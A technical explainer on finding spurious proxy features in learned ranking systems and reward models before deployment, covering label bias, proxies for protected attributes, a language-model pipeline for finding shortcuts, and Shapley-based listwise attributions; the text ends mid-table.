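# Detecting Spurious Proxy Features in Learned Ranking Systems Before Deployment

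## What a proxy feature is and how a ranker learns one

A learned ranking system, or ranker, is a trained model that scores candidate items for a query or a user and sorts them by score. Search engines, recommendation feeds and job-applicant screening tools work this way. Reward models are similar. They score a language model's answers, and training then pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. A ranker learns its scoring rule from past examples, such as records of what people clicked or whom a company hired, so the rule can depend on anything in those records that happened to correlate with a good outcome.

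A feature is any property of an input that can affect the score, such as a column in a table or a pattern in text, images or behaviour. A proxy feature is one that the ranker uses in place of something else, such as a video's length in place of the viewer's enjoyment, or an applicant's postcode in place of race. A ranker that relies on a proxy can do very well in testing and still rank badly or unlawfully after release, so developers and outside reviewers try to find proxies beforehand.

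### From candidates to a sorted list

Large rankers work in stages because scoring every item with the best model would take too long. *Connected Content Retriever* (Tang, 2026) describes the part of the LinkedIn feed that handles posts from a member's own network. The index holds more than a billion entries, and keeping only those from the member's network leaves tens of thousands. A first model scores these within about 120 milliseconds, and a few hundred go on to the final ranking model. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate dense retriever for posts from outside the network. A language model turns the member's profile and history into one vector and each post into another, and the retriever scores each post by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It picks 2,000 candidates out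 of hundreds of millions. Each of these stages is itself a ranker and can have its own proxies. A post that the retriever drops never reaches the final model, so no test of the final model can explain why it is missing.

Training a ranker requires labels. The LinkedIn retriever uses a yes-or-no label for whether the member reacted to the post, commented on it, reposted it or lingered over it. A hiring tool may learn from past hires. A reward model learns from preferences, stated by people or by another AI, between two answers to the same prompt. In each case the developer uses the label because what they would like to train on, such as whether the post was worth reading or the applicant would do the job well, is harder to record.

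There are three common ways to fit scores to labels. The simplest treats each item alone and trains the model to predict its label, say the probability that this member engages with this post. Another takes items in pairs and trains the model to put the preferred one higher. Reward models usually work like this, with

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and r is the score. The third way compares an item with a whole list of others. Ramanujam and colleagues used a loss of this kind, InfoNCE, which for one post that the member engaged with (score s⁺) and several others (scores s₁, s₂, ...) is

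loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/T) / (exp(s⁺/T) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)) ]

with T a constant that sets how sharply score differences count. With a single rival and T = 1, the quantity inside the logarithm is the reward model's formula again. On LinkedIn's data the list loss beat the item-by-item loss, with a recall in the top ten (the share of the right items that the system found) of 0.424 against 0.394.

### Spurious features and shortcuts

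A feature is spurious when it predicts the training label but has no proper bearing on the task, so that its usefulness can vanish in deployment. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal version. Split the input into a core part and a spurious part, and let y be the thing to predict. Then two conditions must hold:

- in the training data, the spurious part and y are not independent given the core part;
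- in deployment, the spurious part and y are independent given the core part.

So in training, the spurious part carries information about y that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. A model that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut.

The term "shortcut" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who used it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In their toy example, a small neural network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, so it easily classified new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes could appear anywhere. Counting white pixels would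 also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the data marked shape as the rule the researchers intended.

Training can settle on a shortcut even when the proper feature is available. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the objective. Ordinary training minimises average error without accounting for which attributes are spurious, so the model relies on whichever feature is easier to learn. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that models also tend towards shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. This should concern anyone who builds recommenders, because a platform knows a video's length to the second but has to guess at a user's taste from a patchy history.

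The two surveys disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. Ye and colleagues call an attribute spurious if it is "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a feature can correlate perfectly with the label and still be spurious. On its view, somebody has to decide which features are relevant to the task, and correlations with the rest are spurious. For rankers, the task-based view seems better, because the formal definition gives different answers depending on what y is. If y is whether a viewer finishes a video, length is not spurious, because it will keep predicting completion. But length can meet both conditions if y is whether the viewer liked the video and the training data uses completion as a substitute.

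### Three kinds of proxy

Some proxies stand in for relevance. Posts with many likes are often good, so a ranker can rely on the like count instead of the post's content. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the feed. LinkedIn's engineers, for example, deliberately built popularity into their retriever.

Other proxy features stand in for a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as sex or race that law or policy forbids the ranking to depend on. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that predicted hiring decisions from résumés and favoured men. Such a proxy need not be spurious in the formal sense. If the employer keeps hiring the same way, features that reveal an applicant's sex will keep predicting its decisions, and accuracy won't drop. The objection to the proxy comes from law or policy. Some researchers formalize this objection as counterfactual fairness, which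 requires that a person's outcome would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different and everything it causes had changed accordingly.

Other proxy features are artefacts of how the data was logged or displayed. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. The equivalent in a ranker is position bias. People click what is at the top of a list, so clicks partly record the previous ranker's choices. Training can add artefacts too. LinkedIn's retriever learns from "easy negatives", which are posts drawn from the rest of the training batch and treated as if the member had seen them and passed them over. *Navigating Shortcuts,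 Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls correlations of this kind sampling-induced. The correlation between short videos and completion is instead world-induced, because short videos really are easier to finish. Better logging can remove a sampling-induced correlation, but collecting more of the same kind of data won't remove a world-induced one.

### Short videos

*Addressing Confounding Feature Issue for Causal Recommendation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the video case. As an invented example, suppose a viewer finishes 70% of the ten-second clips they like and 50% of those they dislike, while for one-minute videos the figures are 40% and 10%. A recommender that predicts completion perfectly and ranks by it will put a short clip the viewer dislikes (50%) above a long one the viewer likes (40%).

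Deleting the length column looks like the obvious cure. He and colleagues explain why it tends to fail. Length and content have causes in common: someone who makes a wedding video makes it long and also picks touching music. Take length away, and the music and everything else that goes with long videos still carry the information. Their own remedy keeps length during training and averages it out when scoring:

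score(u, x) = Σₐ P(a) · f(u, x, a)

Here f is the predicted chance that user u finishes a video with content x and length a, and P(a) is the share of the data with that length. In the invented example, if half of all videos are short, content that suits the viewer scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55 and content that does not scores 0.30, so the suitable content correctly ranks higher whatever the actual length of either video.

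They tested this offline on two public datasets of logged viewing, one from the video app Kwai with 19.4 million interactions and one from WeChat with 7.2 million. They trained the models on completion but tested them on whether the viewer liked the video (Kwai) or read its comments (WeChat). Both signals had almost no correlation with video length.

| Model | Kwai, recall in top 10 | WeChat, recall in top 3 |
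|---|---|---|
| Length among the inputs | 0.0778 | 0.1275 |
| Length column deleted | 0.0759 | 0.1324 |
| Length averaged out when scoring | 0.1089 | 0.1355 |

On Kwai, deleting the video-length column made results slightly worse. The model's only remaining information about a video was its ID number, yet it still gave the shortest videos higher scores. On WeChat, the deletion helped a little and the full correction not much more, which He and colleagues attribute partly to sparser data and partly to the influence of friends on what people watch there. As a check, they applied the same correction to a feature without this distorting effect. The gain on Kwai, measured over the top twenty, was only 0.4%, compared with 30.7% when they corrected for length, so the improvement seems to come from correcting for length rather than from a generally better model.

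Likes and comment-reading are also imperfect records of taste, and a near-zero correlation rules out only a linear link with length. A bigger limitation for anyone reviewing a new ranker is that He and colleagues knew from the start which feature caused the bias. The direction of the bias can also vary. *Alleviating Video-Length Effect for Micro-video Recommendation* (2023), which used data from the same two companies, found that longer videos have a higher average view time, so a recommender trained on watch time may learn to favour them.

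### Why held-out accuracy does not reveal a proxy

Developers normally set aside a random part of the data, train the ranker on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the part they set aside. A random split puts the same correlations in both parts. If people mostly finish short videos in the training data, they also do so in the test data, so a ranker that relies on video length still scores well. Geirhos and colleagues make the strong claim that it is impossible to tell a shortcut from the intended rule using test data from the same distribution.

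Tanaka and colleagues measured how far off such a score can be. Their system predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given mathematical problem, from numerical descriptions of that problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, not the size, so stretching the values with functions that preserve order doesn't change the right answer. When the researchers stretched the values in the test problems with random functions of this kind, the model's R², the share of variation it explains, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A second model, restricted to features that the stretching cannot alter, scored 0.45 both before and after. Anyone who chose between the two on ordinary held-out data would have picked the one that depended on a shortcut.

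Evaluation in a staged system can also hide a proxy. Ramanujam and colleagues scored their retriever by its agreement with LinkedIn's final ranking model, which they treated as the oracle. This makes sense if the aim is to supply that model with items it will rank highly, but it rewards the retriever for reproducing any proxy the final model already has. A live trial won't expose the proxy either if it measures the same behaviour as the training label. For example, if both use completion rate, a feed full of ten-second clips will score well because short clips are easy to finish.

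### Only differences between candidates count

A classifier gives a verdict on each input. A ranker's output is an order, and anything that adds the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the order alone. Take the simplest scoring rule, a weighted sum of features. The gap between candidates a and b is

s(a) − s(b) = Σⱼ wⱼ (xⱼ(a) − xⱼ(b))

where wⱼ is the weight of feature j and xⱼ its value. A feature with an enormous weight does nothing when all the candidates share its value. If a viewer's candidates are all fifteen-second clips, length is idle. For the next viewer, whose candidates run from ten seconds to five minutes, it may settle the whole list. An average over many queries can therefore make a proxy look minor when it decides everything in a few of them, and a change to the retriever can wake a proxy that was asleep in the final model, simply because the candidates now differ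 where they used to be alike.

The size of a change in score is a poor guide for the same reason. When two applicants are nearly tied, a nudge swaps them; when the gap is wide, a large change moves nobody. Reviewers often compare whole orderings instead, with Kendall's tau. Take every pair of items, count the pairs that both orderings put the same way round (C) and the pairs that they put opposite ways round (D), and for n items without ties compute

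tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's tau is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It gives every pair equal weight, so it can stay high even when an important position changes. Suppose a hundred people apply for a job, and a change to one résumé moves its owner from eleventh place to first. Only ten of the 4,950 pairs change order, so tau is still 0.996. But an employer who reads only the first ten applications will now see this applicant, and would not have before.

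### Features without names

All of this is easier when the features have names, but increasingly they do not. *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, November 2026) describes a model called Profile Relevance, which matches members to posts from people they do not follow. It uses embeddings, the vectors that a language model produces from text, and bases the match on attributes such as topic, location, job title, seniority and education. Seniority correlates with age, and location can correlate with ethnicity. X, formerly Twitter, has gone further. When it published code for its feed in January 2026, it said it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). A transformer, the type of network behind language models, now predicts from a user's history how likely each kind of engagement is. The final score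 is a weighted combination of those predictions, according to xAI's *x algorithm*, the documentation for that code.

Publishing the code is of limited help. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann considers the new release less transparent than it seems. Earlier versions of the code visibly gave special treatment to Elon Musk's posts. A similar preference could now be encoded in the transformer's weights without appearing in the code.

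A list of inputs doesn't show what an embedding has picked up from them. In Ramanujam and colleagues' retriever, the text behind a member's vector includes the member's name, location, education and languages, any of which could hint at a protected attribute, but the vector itself is 3,072 unlabelled numbers. The engineers had a related problem with a feature they wanted the model to use. They wrote each post's raw popularity counts into the text, but the correlation between popularity and the retriever's score was −0.0037, practically zero. Then they added popularity as a percentage and cut every post to its first 60 tokens (words or pieces of words). The correlation rose to 0.1156, and recall in the top ten rose from 0.158 to 0.184. Since they made both changes at once, it isn't clear how much each contributed. Popularity was among the inputs both times, so a reviewer who checked only the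 list of inputs would have missed the difference.

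## Listing suspects from the labels and the training data

A reviewer can list suspected proxies from the training data alone, before testing the ranker. It is best to check the label first, because a bad label can make every later check look fine. The next steps are to write down which features ought to affect the ranking, then look for features that reveal a protected attribute and features that correlate with the label. These steps only identify suspects. To find out whether the ranker uses one of them, the reviewer has to change the input and see whether the output changes.

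### What the label records

Health systems in the United States offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many rank patients with a commercial risk score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital, with data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically nominated patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

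The score's inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. Black patients were still sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This gap arose because the manufacturer had used medical costs as the training label, and Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions because they received less care. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

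An audit against the label would have missed this. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so the score predicted cost about equally well for both. What exposed the bias was a second measure of the outcome, one that nobody had trained on. If R is the score and H is a patient's health, the check is whether

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

or in words, whether patients with the same score are equally ill on average. A reviewer can run the same check on any ranker for which there is some independent record of what the label replaces. For a video feed, that might be a survey asking viewers whether they liked what they finished.

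Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. None of them had race among its inputs.

| Label | Share of all costs incurred by the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Number of chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

The three sets of predictions were highly correlated, and a developer could have defended any of the labels, yet the Black share nearly doubled from the first to the last. Doctors had the final say on many patients, but their review helped only slightly. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

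The manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. A new label that combined cost with chronic conditions reduced the bias by 86% on one measure (Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%). A reviewer may not need much data to compare labels this way. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a measure, AEquity, that identified the least biased of the same kinds of label using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available.

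### Which features ought to matter

The next step is to write a list of the features that should affect the ranking, those that shouldn't, and those that people disagree about. The reviewer should do this before seeing any results, since almost any correlation is easy to explain afterwards. For a hiring tool, relevant experience would go in the first group and postcode in the second. People would probably disagree about gaps in employment, and it is better to discuss them before release.

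Listing the suspects takes knowledge of the subject, because statistics alone can't identify them. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were all significant predictors. These have no real bearing on stroke but mark people who use a lot of health care, so the model may work badly for people who use little. Someone with medical knowledge would spot this at once in the list of inputs.

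*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that adding a feature can make predictions of the real outcome worse when the label is a biased stand-in for it. This is a risk for the many developers who include every available feature because they expect training to discard the useless ones. The paper's main example is a model that predicts arrests because nobody can observe crimes directly. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. The person in the heavily policed area probably committed fewer offences to get the same record, so (if the area itself has little effect on crime) they are less likely to offend again. But they are more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore makes it better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting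 crime.

To state the result, let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, X the features already in the model and Z the one under consideration. Suppose that a model trained on Y′ with both predicts f(X) + cZ. Then leaving Z out lowers the squared error on Y whenever, among cases with the same X, Z is uncorrelated with Y or correlates with Y and Y′ in opposite directions. In this linear case, their general formula for the change in error from adding Z becomes

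change = c² · E[Var(Z | X)] − 2c · E[Cov(Z, Y | X)]

The first term is a penalty that comes with any added feature. The second is a gain if Z moves with the true outcome in the direction the model predicts. Let b be the slope of Y on Z at fixed X, which is the weight Z would get if the model could train on the true outcome. For positive c, the change is harmful whenever b is less than c/2. So even a feature with the right sign does harm if training on the label gives it more than twice the weight that training on the true outcome would.

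Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one on all 150 inputs and the other on the 128 that remained after removing past costs and demographics. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients. The result concerns ranking as well as prediction error, because each programme takes patients from the top of the list.

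Calculating b requires the true outcome, which developers usually lack. In a second study, of 25,918 felony arrests, the researchers had to simulate future crime under a range of assumptions, and whether the model should include the neighbourhood depended on the assumption. They suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample where possible. Even a sample too small for training can help developers decide which features to include.

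### Predicting the protected attribute from the other features

Deleting a protected attribute, like deleting video length, can fail because other features still carry the information. A single feature, such as a name on a résumé, can be enough. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also gives the example of browsing history, where the information lies in combinations of features. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls the single features simple proxies and the combinations complex proxies, and offers a framework that flags features with a high capacity to act as simple proxies. Complex proxies are harder to find because each feature looks harmless alone.

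The usual test is to train a classifier to predict the protected attribute from everything the ranker receives. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) did this on several standard datasets in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness setting*. They report AUC, which here is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman; guessing gives 0.5. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, their classifiers reached about 0.94. They then removed the protected attributes and every feature whose correlation with any of them exceeded 0.35. The classifiers still reached about 0.80 using the six remaining features, which included occupation, education and weekly hours.

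All six features would have passed if checked one at a time. Removing the others also reduced the accuracy of the best income model from 87.0% to 83.8%. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes this as a hard choice between removing all the data and keeping biased data.

If a classifier fails to predict an attribute such as gender from the inputs, that is only weak evidence that the inputs contain no proxies for it. On a German credit dataset, one type of classifier predicted gender with an AUC of 0.71, while a neural network given the same columns reached 0.51, which is close to chance. A reviewer who tried only the neural network would have missed the proxies. The test set had only 100 people, so neither figure is precise. Accuracy can also make the inputs seem more predictive than they are. The classifiers on the reduced Adult data were right about 75% of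 the time, but 68% of the people in the data are men, so guessing "male" every time would be right 68% of the time.

A successful prediction shows that the information is available to the ranker, but not whether the ranker uses it. To investigate this, Cornacchia and colleagues took people whom an income model had placed in the lower group and generated 100 altered profiles for each that the model would place in the higher group. They then ran the gender classifier on the altered profiles. On the reduced Adult data, profiles of women flipped to "male" more often than the reverse, but the gap was 18 percentage points for one type of income model and 92 for another, even though both had the same six features. Even a large gap doesn't settle whether the model is at fault. If longer hours properly predict income and men in the data work longer hours, a model that uses only hours will also produce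 flips.

All this requires records of the protected attribute, and many companies don't have them. Some infer race from other data and use the guesses in their audits. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) warns that errors in the guesses can hide real disparities or create false ones, and recommends treating such an audit as a diagnostic tool.

### Features that go with the label

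The remaining suspects are features with a suspicious association with the label. For a yes-or-no feature and a yes-or-no label, the standard measure is the odds ratio

OR = (a × d) / (b × c)

where a is the number of items with both the feature and the label, d the number with neither, and b and c the numbers with only one of the two. A value of 1 means no association. With a ranker, it makes sense to count within each query, since only differences between candidates affect the order. If people click more on recipes than on legal advice, and recipe pages have more pictures, pictures will go with clicks across all queries even if they make no difference among recipes.

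Someone still has to think of the features to count. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives this job to a language model. The paper studies text classifiers, not rankers, and mainly natural language inference, where the classifier decides whether one sentence implies a second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The classifiers are BERT and RoBERTa, two older and fairly small language models, chosen because earlier research had established which shortcuts each of them uses on this task.

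1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. With each pattern it writes a line of Python that returns true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates.
2. The pipeline removes near-duplicates, which left 395. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each line of code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. That left 301. Merging rules with similar wording that fire on much the same examples left 172.
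3. On 70% of the examples, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if rule and label were unrelated. Rules also need an odds ratio of at least 1.5.
4. The surviving rules have to pass again on the other 30%. The pipeline drops rules that cover over 90% of a label's examples, as probably part of its definition, and rules that predict the label too poorly. It scores the rest on odds ratio, coverage and precision, and keeps the top ten.
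5. For each of the ten, the pipeline takes examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. The classifier should predict that label unusually often there if it relies on the pattern.
6. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. Code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B judges the answer without seeing the original label. A pattern counts as used if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

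The third step needs a correction for the number of tests. With 172 rules and three labels, there are 516 pairs, and at a 5% threshold about 26 would pass by chance even if no rule were associated with any label. The pipeline uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the pairs by p-value from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/516, and keeps the first k pairs. This aims to hold the expected share of false positives among the kept pairs to 5%. Here, it kept no pair with a p-value above about 0.004.

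The language-model calls for a full run cost less than $10. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edits on this task and found that 45 kept the right answer.

### Association is not use

All ten patterns passed the fifth step on both classifiers. The edits then confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Five of the ten are below.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's examples | Fall in BERT's probability (points) | Used by |
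|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | 15.0 | both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | 11.1 | both |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | 7.9 | both |
| Absolute words with opposite meanings | contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | 7.4 | neither |

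The strength of an association was a poor guide to its effect. Examples with more than two words in common were entailments only 39% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance, yet this pattern had the largest effect. Relying on such patterns hurts BERT's performance on HANS, a test set that includes many examples where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. BERT scored 52.4% on it, and the best of several methods for reducing this reliance through training raised the score to 65.0%.

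A strong association doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses a pattern, but Ravuru and Srivastava support this point with a weak example. Their example is the pattern with an odds ratio of 10.01, which the pipeline had ranked first. The test had only 27 distinct pairs of original and edited text and, by their own calculation, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The estimated fall of 7.4 points was larger than for two of the patterns that BERT was found to use, so it would be fairer to call this pattern unresolved. The three patterns that BERT used and RoBERTa did not are better evidence, because both classifiers had learned from the same data and RoBERTa's probabilities moved by less than three points. However, these tests also had fewer than 80 pairs for each pattern.

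For sentiment, the pipeline found ten associated patterns in each of two sets of film reviews, nearly all of them lists of words such as "terrible" or "superb". Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough to test, and none counted as used by the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express the sentiment the classifier should detect. The classifier may still use them, because an edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to leave or add other negative language, which the classifier can respond to instead.

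The pipeline can also confirm a legitimate pattern. In a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity, six of its ten patterns contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities. It found these without demographic labels, though it missed "male" and "female". A simpler method that counted single words found only insults. Both classifiers used all ten patterns when the edits removed several at once. But the largest effect, a fall of about 67 points, came from words like "idiot" and "stupid", which a toxicity filter arguably should react to. The reviewer therefore needs the list of features that ought to matter.

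### Preference data for reward models

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first four steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences between language-model answers. They used no reward model, so the results concern only what a reward model could exploit.

- In the Safety part, a refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information went with the preferred answer, with an odds ratio of 161. Apologetic words had an odds ratio of 25.5.
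- In Math, the preferred answer was more likely to include an offer to help solve the problem "step by step" (22.7 for the full phrase).
- In Factuality, section headers went with the preferred answer (2.83).
- In Focus, answers of more than 300 words (6.39) or with more than three bullet points (6.11) tended to lose.
- In Ties, the names of Harry Potter houses went with the preferred answer (3.60), which presumably reflects a few particular questions.

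These need sorting by hand, because refusing to reveal someone's personal information may be the right answer, whereas a section header doesn't make an answer more factual. Ravuru and Srivastava connect the length result with the known length bias of reward models, but that bias usually favours long answers, and in Focus the long ones lose. A reward model with the usual bias would do badly on that part of the benchmark.

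*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces biases in widely used reward models to their training data, where certain surface features were unevenly spread between the answers people chose and those they rejected. In experiments that isolated such features, the models' preferences conflicted with those of most human judges in 39.4% of cases.

### What the rules cannot express

UNMASK can only find features that can be written as a true-or-false rule about the input. It mostly misses topic, style and other features that depend on meaning, which take a more open-ended search to find. In the sixth part of RewardBench2, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, UNMASK rejected all 95 candidate rules. Either that data has no surface patterns to exploit or it has some that the rules couldn't describe, and the pipeline can't distinguish between these cases.

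The edits are also limited because patterns often occur together and the pipeline removes them together. One example contradicted a sentence about temples in Nepal by saying that "no one" knew how to build in a certain style. GPT-4o changed this to say the style was "unknown" and made a few similar changes, which removed four of the ten patterns at once. The fall in probability then counts towards all four, so each pattern's figure is an upper bound on its own contribution. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed patterns one at a time from the online comments, one of the ten, interjections, no longer had a significant effect on BERT.

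## Computing feature attributions for a ranked list

To find out which associations in the training data a ranker learned, a reviewer can compute feature attributions, which are numbers meant to measure how much each feature contributes to the trained ranker's output. Most methods change the inputs many times, rerun the ranker and record how the output changes. They need no access to the ranker's internals, so a reviewer can also use them on a vendor's product.

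The most common attributions are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP is the usual way to estimate them. Both were designed for single-number outputs, such as a price forecast. A ranking is a list, so the reviewer first has to choose a number to describe it, and this choice affects which proxies the attributions reveal.

### The Shapley value

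Let v(S) be the output when the model knows only the features in the set S. Adding feature i changes the output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value of feature i is a weighted average of this change over every set S that leaves i out:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and |S| the number in S. If someone revealed the features one at a time in random order, the weight would be the chance that exactly those in S came before i. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), with a suitable v these are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the gap between the actual output and a baseline, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature must not lose credit when its contribution grows.

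Most models can't run with features missing, so the software masks each hidden feature by overwriting it with a value from background data, a sample of typical inputs. To hide an applicant's experience, for example, it copies in another applicant's experience, and v(S) is the average output over many such draws. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives: drawing every hidden value independently, or using one fixed applicant as the stand-in for everybody. Different stand-ins give different attributions, so reviewers should record which method they used.

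With 46 features there are about 70 trillion sets, so in practice the software estimates the average from a sample of them.

### Scores and ranks

A pointwise attribution explains the score of one item, while a listwise attribution explains the order of the whole list. Pointwise attributions are easier to get because standard SHAP software produces them, but they can mislead. Pliatsika and colleagues give an example with eight college applicants, whose score is

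0.4 × grades + 0.4 × test result + 0.2 × essay

The essay has the smallest weight, but it alone separates the first six applicants, because each one's grades and test results add up to nine. Ranking on the essay alone gives the same top four in the same order. However, a better essay doesn't always change an applicant's rank. If the third applicant's essay improves from 4 to 5, their score rises from 4.4 to 4.6 and they stay third.

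*Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) reports the same problem in text search. In early experiments, the features that made individual documents relevant could not reliably reconstruct the order of the list.

### RankingSHAP step by step

Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, adapt SHAP to whole lists. For a single query, the method works as follows.

1. Run the ranker on the candidates and save the order.
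2. Choose a set of features to keep and draw one row of background data.
3. In every candidate, overwrite all the other features with the values from that row. Since every candidate gets the same values, the hidden features can no longer tell them apart.
4. Rank the altered candidates.
5. Reduce the result to one number, for example Kendall's tau between the new order and the saved one.
6. Repeat with many feature sets and background rows, and combine the numbers with the Shapley formula.

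Existing SHAP software can do the last step unchanged, because it only needs a function that takes a mask and returns a number.

Here is an invented example with two applicants and two features. Applicant A has merit 2.6 but attended a university that the ranker penalises, so the ranker multiplies A's score by 0.7, giving 1.82. Applicant B has merit 2.0 and no penalty. B therefore ranks first, and the values are:

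| Features the ranker can see | Resulting order | Tau with the original order |
|---|---|---|
| Merit and university | B, A | 1 |
| University only | B, A | 1 |
| Merit only | A, B | −1 |
| Neither | tie | 0 |

With two features, each of the two changes in the formula has a weight of ½:

university = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − (−1)) = 1.5

merit = ½ × (−1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = −0.5

The two values sum to 1, the tau of the original order with itself. The negative value for merit means that merit by itself would have put the applicants in the opposite order, not that it lowers anyone's score.

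A pointwise attribution of the same two scores is quite different. Suppose the background is a single ordinary applicant with merit 1.5 and no penalty.

| What the attribution explains | Merit | University |
|---|---|---|
| The order of A and B | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A's score | 0.94 | −0.62 |
| B's score | 0.50 | 0 |

Merit has the larger attribution for both applicants, so a reviewer who averaged the two rows would conclude that the ranker relied mostly on merit. The listwise attribution correctly shows that the university decided the order, but not whether the ranker favoured or penalised the university, or whom this affected. The pointwise attribution for A does show the penalty. Heuss and colleagues suggest using listwise attributions to find unusual queries and pointwise ones to find the items responsible.

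### A hiring model with known biases

To test the method against a known answer, Heuss and colleagues wrote a hiring model by hand. It scores candidates by these rules:

- Add up skills, experience and grades, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Universities grade differently, so the model rescales each grade using the scale of the candidate's university.
- Multiply the score by 0.7 if the candidate attended the penalised university.
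- Multiply it by 0.1 if the candidate fails the minimum requirements for the job, unless they attended the favoured university.

One comparison tested RankingSHAP, using tau, against pointwise SHAP and a greedy method that selects at most two features, each time adding the one that most helps to reproduce the order. It left out Rank-LIME, which can't easily handle categorical features such as university name. The comparison used five queries, each with three or four candidates.

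| Query | What a good explanation should show | RankingSHAP | Pointwise SHAP | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average: same university, one candidate fails the requirements | Requirements matter most | yes | yes | no |
| Favoured: adds an unqualified candidate from the favoured university | University matters more, requirements less | yes | yes | yes |
| Qualified: everyone meets the requirements | Requirements don't matter | yes | no | yes |
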